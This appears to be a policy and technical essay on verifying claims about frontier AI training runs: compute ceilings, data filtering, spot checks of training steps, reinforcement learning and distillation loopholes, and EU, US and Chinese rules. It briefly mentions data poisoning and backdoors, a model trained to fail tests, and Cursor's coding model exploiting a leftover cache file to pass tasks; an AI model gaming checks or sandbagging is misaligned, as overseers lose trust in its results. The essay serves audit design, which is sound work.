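Some training data affect a model in ways that no reader could detect from the text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a model that acquires a fondness for cats from sequences of numbers, which a classifier looking for text about cats would not flag. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several of OpenAI's models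 and also showed it in a smaller open model.

The evidence for subliminal learning so far comes from fine-tuning. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common, lightweight fine-tuning method. If that is right, subliminal learning may be a minor problem for pre-training and a larger one for later stages.

A dishonest trainer could also test forbidden documents against a public classifier and rewrite them until they pass. The auditor could make this harder by keeping a second classifier secret, publishing only its fingerprint, and revealing it after the trainer has committed to the dataset. Honest trainers couldn't filter their data with the second classifier beforehand, so the rule would have to tolerate some flagged documents. A secret classifier would still miss data whose effect doesn't show in the text.

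Human readers could look for mistakes that both classifiers make, but random samples are a poor way to find them. If 1 in 10,000 documents is on the forbidden topic, a random sample of 4,000 contains an average of 0.4 forbidden documents. The auditor would do better to test the classifier on documents that experts have identified as forbidden before allowing anyone to name that classifier in a declaration.

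### Rules about particular works

Copyright and privacy rules raise a different problem because they concern particular texts and how the developer obtained them. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, argue that legal liability can arise as soon as a developer copies a protected work without permission. On this view, later filtering the model's answers or making it "unlearn" the work doesn't undo the violation. They also consider it unrealistic to find and remove every protected or harmful item from a modern dataset before training. They conclude that developers should be able to prove that they followed a lawful process from the start.

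A trainer can prove that an exact file is absent from the training data. It builds a second Merkle tree with the documents' hashes in numerical order and proves that both trees contain the same documents. It then opens the two adjacent hashes between which the missing file's hash would fall. This would work for a list of known illegal images or a particular digital edition of a book, but it does not rule out a copy that differs by even a comma.

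Claims about permission to use data need evidence from outside the dataset. The commitment by Akgül and colleagues covers each document's source and licence, so a trainer can't alter those entries later. An auditor would still have to contact the publisher to check whether the licence was genuine.

### What imperfect filtering still achieves

A filter doesn't have to catch everything to be useful. The *Deep Ignorance* team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and one without, and tested what they knew about the target topic:

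| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on the target topic | 43% | 34–37% | 25% |
| Same topic, without showing the options | 36% | 24–27% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56–58% | Not applicable |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions without visible options, though their general ability barely changed. They did somewhat better when they could see the options, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The team had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question.

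The effect of filtering also lasted when the team trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens about the target topic, over 10,000 steps. The models remained much more resistant to this retraining than models with safeguards added after the original training. This matters most for models with published weights, since anyone can retrain those.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can look up the material online. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably make models harder to provoke into harmful behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests this is because filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its data, but not for general tendencies, which it can pick up almost anywhere. The experiments used fairly weak models and a single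 topic, so they don't show how well a much larger model could work out the missing information.

These findings are consistent with the poisoning experiments. A backdoor needs only a few hundred documents written for the purpose, so the 2% that slip past a filter could be enough. A model seems to need many more documents to gain expertise in a scientific field, so removing 98% of them makes a real difference. A proven claim about a classifier is therefore decent evidence that a trainer has limited a model's knowledge of a field, but poor evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor.

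It would also improve on current disclosures. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

### China's sampling standard

China has a standard with numerical tests for training data. *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, took effect in November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. A 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), already used a "sampling qualified rate", the share of samples free of any listed risk.

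The standard lists 29 types of "illegal and unhealthy" content in training data, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. The list has no separate entry for dangerous scientific knowledge, so the standard's purpose differs from that of most frontier AI rules, but its sampling method could serve either purpose.

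Providers have to sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is bad, they may not use the source. The standard sets no minimum sample size for this check, so a source that should fail can pass by luck. If 10% of a source is bad and the provider samples 20 items, there is a 39% chance that at most one of them is bad, which meets the 5% limit.

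Providers must then filter all their training data. An appendix, labelled "for reference", describes two tests of the result for each type of data, such as text or images:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Bad items that a billion could still contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read the items | 4,000 items | 96% | About 48 million |
| Keywords or a classifier | 10% of the data | 98% | About 20 million, by the program's own verdicts |

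The last column assumes the data only just pass, and uses 99% confidence. In the manual test, the data pass if inspectors find no more than 160 bad items among 4,000. If they find exactly 160, the true share of bad items could be as high as 4.8%. The same sample could support a far stricter limit, because finding no bad items would show the share is below 0.12%.

The automatic test samples enough documents to find very rare ones. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among a billion, a 10% sample would contain about 25 of them, and the chance of missing them all would be negligible. But the provider would still pass even if the program recognised all 25, because they would make up 0.000025% of the sample and the pass mark allows 2%.

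The appendix also doesn't require the provider to commit to a dataset before the inspectors draw their sample, so a provider could show them a clean dataset and train on a different one. Publishing the dataset's Merkle root before the sampling would cost almost nothing, and spot checks during training could then test whether the chips were reading the dataset the inspectors had approved.

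## Checking the training regime

Two developers can use the same data and compute and still produce different models because they train in different ways. Claims about the training regime limit how a developer can train the model. Coarse claims cover basic features of the run, such as that it uses next-token prediction, that the optimiser is AdamW, or that there is no reinforcement-learning phase. Fine claims specify the learning rate, the order of documents, the mix of sources or the tokens that count towards the error at every step. Checking coarse claims takes fairly few resources. Checking fine claims can take hundreds of times as many resources as checking a compute ceiling, and the auditor may still miss a short violation.

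### Reading a coarse claim from the specification

The training specification lists the operations in a step, so a coarse claim about the regime, such as "next-token prediction only", is a claim about that file. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the file stays private, but the trainer can prove that the file matching the published hash has a certain property. For this claim, the trainer could run a public program on the file inside the proof. The program would confirm that the error comes from comparing predictions with the next token in the dataset, and that no operation generates text or scores an answer. The file is short, so the trainer could produce this proof with little compute before training starts.

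The genesis proof and spot checks then test whether the machines follow the file. If a trainer secretly spent 5% of the steps on reinforcement learning, 90 full-step checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. Traffic between the machines might reveal it sooner, because they don't exchange gradients while a model is writing answers.

The schema has entries for the layers, the optimiser and the output head, but no separate entry for the loss, the formula that calculates a prediction's error. A regulator should require one, because the loss is a large part of what distinguishes one training regime from another.

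Even with that entry, "no reinforcement learning" needs a careful definition. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right. A basic form of reinforcement learning gives each answer a weight equal to its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the average reward, which here is 0.25. A positive weight makes the model more likely to write that answer again, and a negative weight makes it less likely:

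| Method | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Next-token prediction on all four answers | +1 | +1 |
| Next-token prediction on the right answer only | +1 | 0 |

The method in the last row trains a model on its own successful answers, which rewards success even though the specification describes plain next-token prediction. Researchers already train models this way. A ban on reinforcement learning therefore has to cover text that the model writes during the run, as well as the loss. Fixing the whole dataset in advance would exclude such text, unless the trainer is allowed to add data by dated amendment.

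A regulator might prefer to limit reinforcement learning instead of banning it. Shavit lists the share of steps spent on it among the properties an auditor could determine. But steps are a poor unit for a limit, because one step can contain a few short answers or thousands of long ones. A limit on the compute used for reinforcement learning would be harder to get around, and the running counter for compute could keep a separate tally for each regime.

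### Brief departures from a fine claim

Even the order of the training data can change the result a great deal. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 batches of text, generated by successive versions of a model as it improved. With the batches in their original order, the copy's score on a maths test rose from about 57% to about 70%. With the order reversed, the score reached 70% within 100 steps and then fell back to about 57%.

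A brief departure from a fine-grained claim about the training regime is hard to detect. Suppose a trainer declares that all tokens count equally towards the error, but for 200 steps gives extra weight to passages about software exploits. The model is still the declared size, the right documents arrive in the right order, and the machines take the declared number of steps and exchange the usual amount of data. The trainer can even publish accurate fingerprints of what the chips did, and these will match the network tap. The auditor can detect the change only by checking one of those 200 steps against the specification. Peigné and colleagues therefore expect fine-grained regime claims to need close to 500 full-step checks, the number they allow for a trainer who adapts to the audit.

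In a run of 100,000 steps, the formula for missed violations gives these chances of detection, assuming that a check of a bad step always exposes it:

| Steps that depart from the claim | 500 checks ($7 million) | 1,000 checks ($14 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 200 | 63% | 86% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The auditor would need 2,301 checks, costing about $32 million, to find the 200-step departure 99% of the time. At 16 million tokens per step, the largest batch size in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, those 200 steps would cover 3.2 billion tokens. That is more than ten times as much text as *Deep Ignorance* used when it tried to teach its filtered models the missing topic.

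The auditor can improve the odds of catching bad steps with the same number of checks by dividing the run into 500 blocks of 200 steps and checking one random step in each. An unbroken stretch of 200 bad steps must fill one block or parts of two, so the chance of catching it rises from 63% to at least 75%. If the trainer scatters the bad steps instead, the chance is still at least as high as with ordinary random sampling.

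Some departures are also much cheaper to find than the table indicates. A doubled learning rate changes the update of every weight, so the auditor can detect it by checking a few entries in one update. Each check costs no more than $12, so 2,301 of them would cost at most about $28,000. The auditor can test the order and mix of documents just as cheaply at the model's input. Extra weight on a few passages is harder to find because the auditor has to pick the right tokens as well as the right step, so a general guarantee still needs the expensive checks.

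Proving every training step would remove the risk of missing a bad one. Akgül and colleagues' system does this and enforces the rules of the AdamW optimiser, but only for light fine-tuning and with simplified arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues describe a possible upgrade that would chain proofs of all the steps in a run, but they don't consider it ready. With that upgrade, the auditor would still have to sample the calculations within each step unless the proofs also became more thorough.

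### Reinforcement learning

The base design covers only the pre-training of dense models, so it can't verify a reinforcement-learning phase that a trainer openly declares. The difficulty is that the model writes its own training data:

1. The software picks a batch of tasks, such as maths problems.
2. The current model writes several answers to each task, choosing every token at random according to its own probabilities.
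3. A program or another model scores the answers.
4. The update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The updated model writes the answers for the next step.

Nobody can list these answers before the run, because they depend on weights that don't exist yet. But the weights and the task determine each answer if the trainer declares the seed that generates the random numbers. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 70% and "15" a probability of 30%. The software takes the next random number between 0 and 1 from the seed and writes "12" if the number is below 0.7. Anyone with the same weights, task and seed gets the same answer.

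Peigné and colleagues therefore propose that the trainer commit to the procedure for generating the data. The declaration would include the seeds and sampling settings, the reward rule, a fingerprint of the tasks, and the reference model, which is a frozen earlier version used to keep the new model from drifting too far. When the auditor picks a step, the trainer proves that the declared model and seeds produce the stored answers, that the scores follow the reward rule, and that the update uses those scores. Some methods also limit how far one update can change the probability of a token, and the proof must then show whether the limit applied to each sampled token.

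Without the seeds, a trainer could sample 1,000 answers to a question, keep the eight that push the model in a forbidden direction, and truthfully prove that the model generated all eight.

Exact arithmetic matters even more in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Sheng and colleagues repeated the updates of a finished run, using its saved answers and scores in the original order. Identical arithmetic would have produced the same model, but the new run drifted from the original, and its score on the maths test fell almost to zero by step 100. They show mathematically how the update rule can amplify tiny numerical differences. So an auditor who recreates a late step from an old checkpoint can't rely on an approximate replay.

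Real systems are also more complicated than the five steps above. To avoid waiting for slow answers, the software can pause an unfinished answer, update the model and let the new version continue. *RollVerify* (2026) describes a system in which successive versions of the model write successive segments of one answer. To prove where such an answer came from, the trainer needs every version that wrote part of it. For a 405-billion-parameter model, five versions take up about 4 terabytes.

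For coding agents, the model also uses tools in a simulated computer, and the tools' output becomes part of the text it reads next. The declaration would have to fix the tools and the simulated computer too. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) points out that the software around a commercial coding agent writes summaries, saves memories and starts helper agents. In an ordinary log, all of this looks like the model's own writing. The trainer would need a record that separates the software's text from the model's before it could prove that the model wrote any given passage.

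### Why rule-based rewards come first

Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with rewards that a fixed program can calculate, such as whether code passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. The developer DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in this style. The specification can include the program, and the auditor can check a score by rerunning the program.

If a run uses a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer, that model needs its own declaration, with its own data, starting weights and spot checks. The main run's declaration has to refer to it. A flaw anywhere in that chain weakens the claim about the final model.

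Even if the rewards are fixed, the tasks may change during the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about the company's coding model, says the team selected and created harder tasks throughout the run as the model improved. For some tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. A trainer can't list such tasks in advance, but it could commit to the programs they come from and the method for creating them, or add each new set in a dated amendment.

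A proof that the scores followed the rule also doesn't show that the model learned what the rule's designers wanted. In one of Cursor's tasks, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. The team used monitoring agents to discover such tricks. A zero-knowledge proof of the scores would still have been valid, because the tests did pass.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

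Mixture-of-experts models raise a similar problem inside each step, because the model selects during the run which calculations to perform. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a small network called the router scores every expert for each token and picks the few with the highest scores.

Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.7, and the model uses the two with the highest scores. Expert 1 is chosen, but experts 3 and 4 are tied, so the specification needs a rule, such as choosing the lower-numbered expert. The trainer would publish a fingerprint of the choices at every step. For a checked token, it would then prove that the router produced the scores and that no rejected expert scored higher than a chosen one. Otherwise a trainer could override the router, for instance to send all text on one subject to the same expert.

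Peigné and colleagues list several other changes the design would need. Most large models spread their experts over many machines, so the contents of each message depend on the router's choices, and the auditor needs a record of those choices to tell which bytes belong to which token. The specification also has to include the penalty that training usually adds to stop the router from overusing a few experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on a software library for such training, also covers token dropping, in which an overloaded expert skips some of its tokens. If a declaration left out this rule, an honest trainer's proofs would fail.

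Checking the training of a mixture-of-experts model looks possible. In tests by Peigné and colleagues, the exchange of data between experts was already deterministic at every size they tried. They expect the computation needed for a proof to depend mainly on the number of parameters each token uses, so a model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters per token would take much less computation to check than a dense model with 1 trillion. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) shows how to prove the router, the selection of experts and the experts' calculations when a model answers prompts. It doesn't cover the backward pass, which training also needs.

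### How much of frontier training the base design leaves out

Few leading models are now pre-trained as dense networks. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major frontier model with published weights in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes one from the start-up Arcee AI that has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Companies that keep their weights private disclose less about their designs, so it is harder to establish what share of their models use a mixture of experts.

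Reinforcement learning has also grown quickly. Peigné and colleagues start with pre-training partly because it remains the largest single block of training compute, but that isn't true of every model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the team scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from the previous version, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. Verifying only the pre-training of such a model would cover less than half of its training compute.

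Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that the main labs are concentrating on scaling compute for reinforcement learning. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, says most of its work is now for reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*), but its orders don't show how much compute its customers use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found experimentally that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are far too small to establish the best share for a frontier model.

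Reinforcement learning's share of compute also understates its share of chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations takes twice as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

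A regulator could still use the base design to verify a dense model's pre-training and treat later stages as unverified. For a recent mixture-of-experts model with a long reinforcement-learning phase, it could verify neither the pre-training nor the reinforcement learning. The two extensions therefore matter more to the design's usefulness than more efficient proofs for dense models would.

### Next-token training on a reasoning model's answers

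Even if both extensions worked and a trainer proved that its run contained no reinforcement learning, the model could still have many of the skills that reinforcement learning produces. It could have learned them through distillation, which means training on another model's answers.

It works because next-token prediction is a form of imitation. Suppose a model π wrote the answers and a new model q trains on them. The new model's average error is

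average of −log q(answer) = KL(π ‖ q) + a constant

KL(π ‖ q) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's, and is zero only when the two match. The constant term in the error doesn't depend on the new model, so the new model can lower its error only by writing more like the old one, which includes copying any skills and habits that show in the old model's answers.

Sheng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and saved all its answers. They then trained a copy of the starting model on those answers with next-token prediction, taking one step per batch. They gave the copy no scores and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Throughout training, its results on four tests stayed within an average of 0.2–1.1 percentage points of those from the reinforcement learning run.

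The copy didn't even need most of the answers. Repeated training on the last of the 1,000 batches was enough to come within one percentage point of the final model on three tests. In the maths run, that batch held 4,096 answers. The result on a set of logic puzzles is especially clear:

| Training after the base model | Average gap to the reinforcement-learning model |
|---|---|
| None | 71.9 percentage points |
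| Next-token prediction on the last batch | 0.9 |
| Next-token prediction on all 1,000 batches | 0.3 |

A smaller model with 360 million parameters needed more data. On a test of school mathematics, using only the last batch left a gap of 5.2 points, while using the last 50 reduced it to 0.9. A different model, with 600 million parameters, also picked up the skills by training on the larger model's saved answers. It did about as well on two maths tests as one trained on fresh answers from the finished model. On two harder tests, the last batch alone sometimes fell short.

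Sheng and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result, in which Chen and colleagues recovered much of a reasoning model's performance from a small set of correct answers. They suggest that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into discovering better answers, and that learning from those answers afterwards takes comparatively little.

A trainer could run reinforcement learning elsewhere, keep a few thousand answers and place them at the end of a declared dataset. Every proof would pass because the declared run would use next-token prediction, but the compute counter would leave out the reinforcement learning run that produced the answers. In a dataset of a billion documents, 4,096 answers make up 0.0004%.

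The experiments don't show that this would work equally well at the frontier. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, the tasks were mostly maths and puzzles, and the copies trained on the saved answers alone, without billions of other documents mixed in. But the trainer can put the answers together at the end of the training data, where they are likely to have the most effect.

Regulators could require trainers to label all text written by models, name the model that wrote it and add that model's training compute to the counter. But a dishonest trainer would leave off the label, and even an honest one can't label everything, because ordinary web pages now contain text from reasoning models. A classifier could flag long worked solutions, but it would also flag textbooks, and the trainer could rewrite the solutions to evade it.

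A regulator that bans reinforcement learning because of the skills it produces also has to test the finished model for those skills. Shavit suggests rules that cover both training and skills, such as a cap on the benchmark score of any model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. A developer could evade that rule by distilling such a model into a new one that has had no reinforcement learning. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to every model above a given size, whatever training regime the developer declared.

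## Writing the attestation into a rule

The main AI laws in the EU and the US call for estimates and promises about training, but none requires a trainer to prove that a run stayed within a limit. A legislature that wanted such proof would also have to decide what the technical designs leave open, such as how far a plan may change and what happens when a trainer can't answer a challenge.

### What the law asks before and during training

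The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an advance declaration. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, since companies reserve chips long in advance. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute.

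Unlike an attestation, the duty requires the provider to show that its model is above the threshold, not below it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold sends nothing, so the Commission has no dated figure to compare with the finished run. The estimate also doesn't bind the provider, which can report 2.3 × 10²⁵ and then use 5 × 10²⁵ without exceeding any ceiling.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement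 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size can question a provider's documents but could hardly check large training runs by hand.

In the US, a 2023 executive order required companies to report ongoing and planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly and have them cover any such run planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

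Several states have since passed laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers those of California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. SB 53 applies once a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them for not following it. The framework is therefore an enforceable promise, but it limits compute, data or training methods only if the developer chooses to include such limits.

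In Congress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act used a similar trigger. It would cover any company that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill's main elements as transparency reports, independent audits, incident reports and an emergency power.

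*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (December 2026), describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so its main check comes after training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could affect training directly. None of the three is law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

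| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Estimate |
| 2023 US order and proposed Commerce rule | Order revoked, rule never finalised | Reports on current and planned runs above 10²⁶ | Estimate |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework, from the start of training | Promise |
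| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same | Promise |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Similar trigger, with independent audits | Promise, partly audited |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval comes at release | Evaluation of the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside the company | Inspection |

### What counts as training compute

Legislators chose compute largely because a company can estimate it before the model exists. The European Commission also likes that compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, though it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities.

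Under its guidelines, that number should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (text written by other models). If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it adds up the compute used to train them. It can leave out recalculation, evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models.

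A running counter like the one Peigné and colleagues propose would give a different total, because it covers only operations in the declared run. For example, a 400-billion-parameter model that generates 10 trillion tokens of training text before the run uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. That is 80% of the EU threshold, and the counter would leave it out. Anyone writing a ceiling into a rule therefore has to specify whether it applies to the run or to the legal total. If it applies to the legal total, the trainer also has to declare the work done before the run.

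Developers could exploit two exclusions in the guidelines, which don't require them to count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were generated by its own 400-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the text takes 0.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of about a quarter of the threshold. Training the larger model may have taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of which counts. Read literally, the guidelines would also let the developer exclude the compute used to generate the text if it first put the text online.

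### Whether compute still tracks capability

The EU threshold dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. France and Germany had already pushed to raise the threshold to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

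Better training methods create the opposite problem. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are no longer exceptional, but it would also exempt more models that can do what only the most advanced could in 2023.

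Post-training weakens the link further. Sheng and colleagues' experiments showed that a model can pick up the results of a long reinforcement-learning run from a small set of saved answers. Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model write longer chains of reasoning before it answers, and the compute this uses isn't counted in the training total.

These objections are less serious when the threshold only decides which models regulators examine more closely. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. A 2025 Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, likewise used a compute threshold to select models for mandatory government testing. The objections are more serious when the threshold is a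 ceiling meant to keep dangerous abilities out of a model. A cryptographic proof would make the compute count more reliable, but it wouldn't make compute a better measure of what the model can do.

### Predicting capabilities before training

A declaration could instead state what the trainer expects the model to do. Developers can predict some of this well. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the team accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The team also predicted its score on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Meta's Llama 3 team used small models to forecast the 405-billion-parameter model's score on a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

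Other abilities are harder to forecast. OpenAI's report mentions a task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Long tasks are especially hard to forecast because one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A small model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, so a test with 100 attempts would probably show no successes. A larger model that gets each step right 90% of the time, less than double the small model's rate, succeeds in 35% of attempts.

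Many of the dangerous skills that regulators worry about involve long tasks like this. A forecast in a declaration is still useful as an estimate that helps the regulator decide when to test the model. The European Commission already invites providers to submit forecast benchmark results when they contest a classification. But punishing trainers for wrong forecasts would mostly encourage them to forecast high scores for every model.

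### Testing the finished model

Regulators therefore also need ex-post attestations about the finished model. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the trainer proves the result of a test once, against the final weights and the completed record of the run. A rule could require the following sequence:

1. The trainer closes the training record, whose last entry fixes the final weights.
2. The auditor reveals the test questions.
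3. The trainer proves that those weights produce a certain score.
4. The trainer shows that the model it releases has the same weights.

*zkLLMPoT* follows this order so the trainer can't prepare the model for the questions. Its proofs took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, and an auditor could check a proof for a 512-token text in under half a second. A proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. At that rate, a test with 1,000 short questions would take about 36 hours. Tests in which a model writes long answers are harder to prove, although Xia and colleagues describe recent systems that prove a whole answer at once instead of one token at a time.

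Regulators won't know every test they need when the trainer signs the attestation. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, allows tests to be added later. The trainer first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can later ask the trainer to calculate other things about the data or the model. A rule based on this approach would have to set how long the trainer must keep the dataset and the weights.

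A valid proof of a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. The auditor may have used poor prompts, or the trainer may have taught the model to fail the test in a way that later fine-tuning would undo. If the trainer did this during a declared run, spot checks on the data and training regime might reveal it, but they could easily miss a few hundred documents.

A test at the end also comes too late for some risks. By then the trainer can already use the model internally, and someone may be able to steal it. A rule could use the compute counter to trigger earlier tests, for instance at 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run with a ceiling of 4.5 × 10²⁵. Each test would apply to the weights at that point, and the rule could forbid further training until the model passed.

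### Binding claims and margins

A rule could first bind the trainer to the limits on compute and steps, because they are the easiest to check. It could later cover coarse claims about the training regime and results from a named classifier. China's standard for training data shows that regulators are willing to set numerical limits on content. The file should also include the learning rate, the number of chips and the expected test scores, but the trainer should be able to change these without breaking the rule.

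The EU's 30% margin suits an estimate. A binding ceiling needs a different kind of margin, because the counter follows the specification exactly and the only uncertainty is whether the plan will change. The trainer can choose its own margin by declaring a higher ceiling, but it would have an incentive to declare far more than it needs unless a higher ceiling brought heavier duties. A rule could tie security requirements and the number of tests to the declared ceiling instead of the compute used. A trainer that declared 10²⁶ to be safe would then have to protect and test its model as if it had used that much.

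### Amendments and delays

Minor amendments could take effect as soon as the trainer publishes them. Raising the ceiling should require the regulator's permission, and a slow answer could be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 16,384 chips costs nearly $800,000 a day, so a trainer that had to stop and wait two weeks for an answer would lose about $11 million.

The trainer can avoid this by applying early. If it applies when the counter reaches 80% of the ceiling in a 100-day run, it has about 20 days left at a steady pace. A rule could require the regulator to answer within 14 days. If no answer comes, the rule should keep the old ceiling in force, because otherwise an overworked regulator would approve requests by failing to answer them.

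The EU guidelines contain a small precedent. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

### Who holds the audit seed

A national regulator could generate the audit seed and keep it secret until the record is frozen, but a single official could leak it. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking outsourced training, avoids the need for a long-held secret by drawing the sample only after the trainer has posted its commitments. A committee then checks the selected parts. This works as long as most members are honest, but the design doesn't keep the data private in a dispute.

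Rival states would probably not trust one another's regulators with the seed. Each could commit to its own random number, and a hash of all the numbers could serve as the seed. Nobody could predict the sample without knowing every number, so one honest state would be enough to keep it unpredictable. The state due to reveal its number last could still work out the sample first and refuse if it was bad for its company. Naming a public source of random numbers in the rule before the run would remove that opportunity.

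In the version that audits a run in windows, Peigné and colleagues treat a missing seed as non-compliance, like a missing proof. That makes sense in a protocol, but a law should not punish a trainer because the auditor lost the seed. The law would need to provide a backup seed, such as the next number from a public source.

### When the trainer can't answer

In the design by Peigné and colleagues, a missing answer counts as a failed check, but records can also be lost when disks fail. If each selected record has a 0.1% chance of having been lost, a trainer facing 459 checks has a 37% chance of being unable to answer at least one.

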